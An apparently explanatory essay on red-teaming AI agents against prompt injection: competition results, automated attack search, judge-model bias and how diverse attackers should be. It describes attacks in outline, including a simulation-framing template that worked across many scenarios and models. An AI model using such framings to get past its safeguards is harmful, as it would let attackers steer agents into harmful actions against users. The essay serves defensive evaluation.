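Models can also enter an independent evaluation in less obvious ways. People wrote the attacks in the 2025 competition, but Dziemian and colleagues used Gemini models to sort them by strategy, and one of the models under test was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *HoF-Bench*, the judge was a larger version of GPT-5.6 and the top-scoring model was a smaller one. The judge was not told which model had produced each answer, but it could still have favoured explanations similar to its own. Neither case shows that the results were wrong, but both are reasons for assessors to report which models they used to write, sort and judge attacks, and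 for people to check some of the responses that the judge marked as safe.

Outside institutions can also compare data that no single developer has. After the competition, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the UK and US government AI institutes received all of them. Only the full set can show which attacks beat models from several companies.

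### When variety is worth the cost

AutoPI's broad search adds variety, but with the same computing budget it broke about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill. The stronger, narrower attacker would be better for finding out whether a model can be broken at all, while training a defence requires different kinds of attack. The broad search took only 96 GPU-hours for 949 scenarios, which is tiny compared with GPT-Red's training, so a large developer could run both.

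Some weaknesses may be too rare to matter. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound because the competition's participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. They add, however, that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside documents a day.

An attack that is rare during testing can also become common once somebody discovers it, as the cyclic attack in Go did after researchers published it. In the competition, one of the 464 participants wrote a template that told the model it was inside a simulation, and versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A smaller or more uniform group could easily have missed it.

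Panfilov and colleagues' results support a different objection, that a strong attacker related to the target may find more weaknesses than a weak unrelated one. This is probably true if a developer can use only one attacker. If the developer can use several, the better choice depends on what the others have already found. In the opening example, the testers each miss 10% of weaknesses and share half of their misses. Suppose the developer adds a weak outsider that finds only 30% of weaknesses, independently of what the others find.

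| Already in use | Extra weaknesses found by another similar tester | Extra weaknesses found by the weak outsider |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Two testers | 0.25% | 1.6% |

A similar tester is a better choice than the weak outsider for the second tester, but the outsider is the better choice for the third. This assumes that half the misses are shared. If only a tenth were, a third similar tester would still be more useful than the outsider.

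To measure the effect of shared lineage, researchers could freeze one defender and attack it with strong and weak models from its own family and from others, giving each the same computing budget. They would count only the weaknesses that the developer's existing attacker had missed, and check them with programs or people instead of a related model. If unrelated attackers found more of these weaknesses than equally strong relatives did, lineage would matter independently of capability. Panfilov and colleagues' grid could give an early indication by showing whether models attack their own families less successfully than their capabilities predict.

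To find out whether the extra weaknesses are worth finding, researchers could train one copy of the defender on attacks from the related models and another on an equal number from the unrelated models. They could then test both copies against a new attacker and against attacks people have used on deployed systems. If the second copy resisted no more of these attacks than the first, the developer could reasonably spend the money on a stronger attacker instead.
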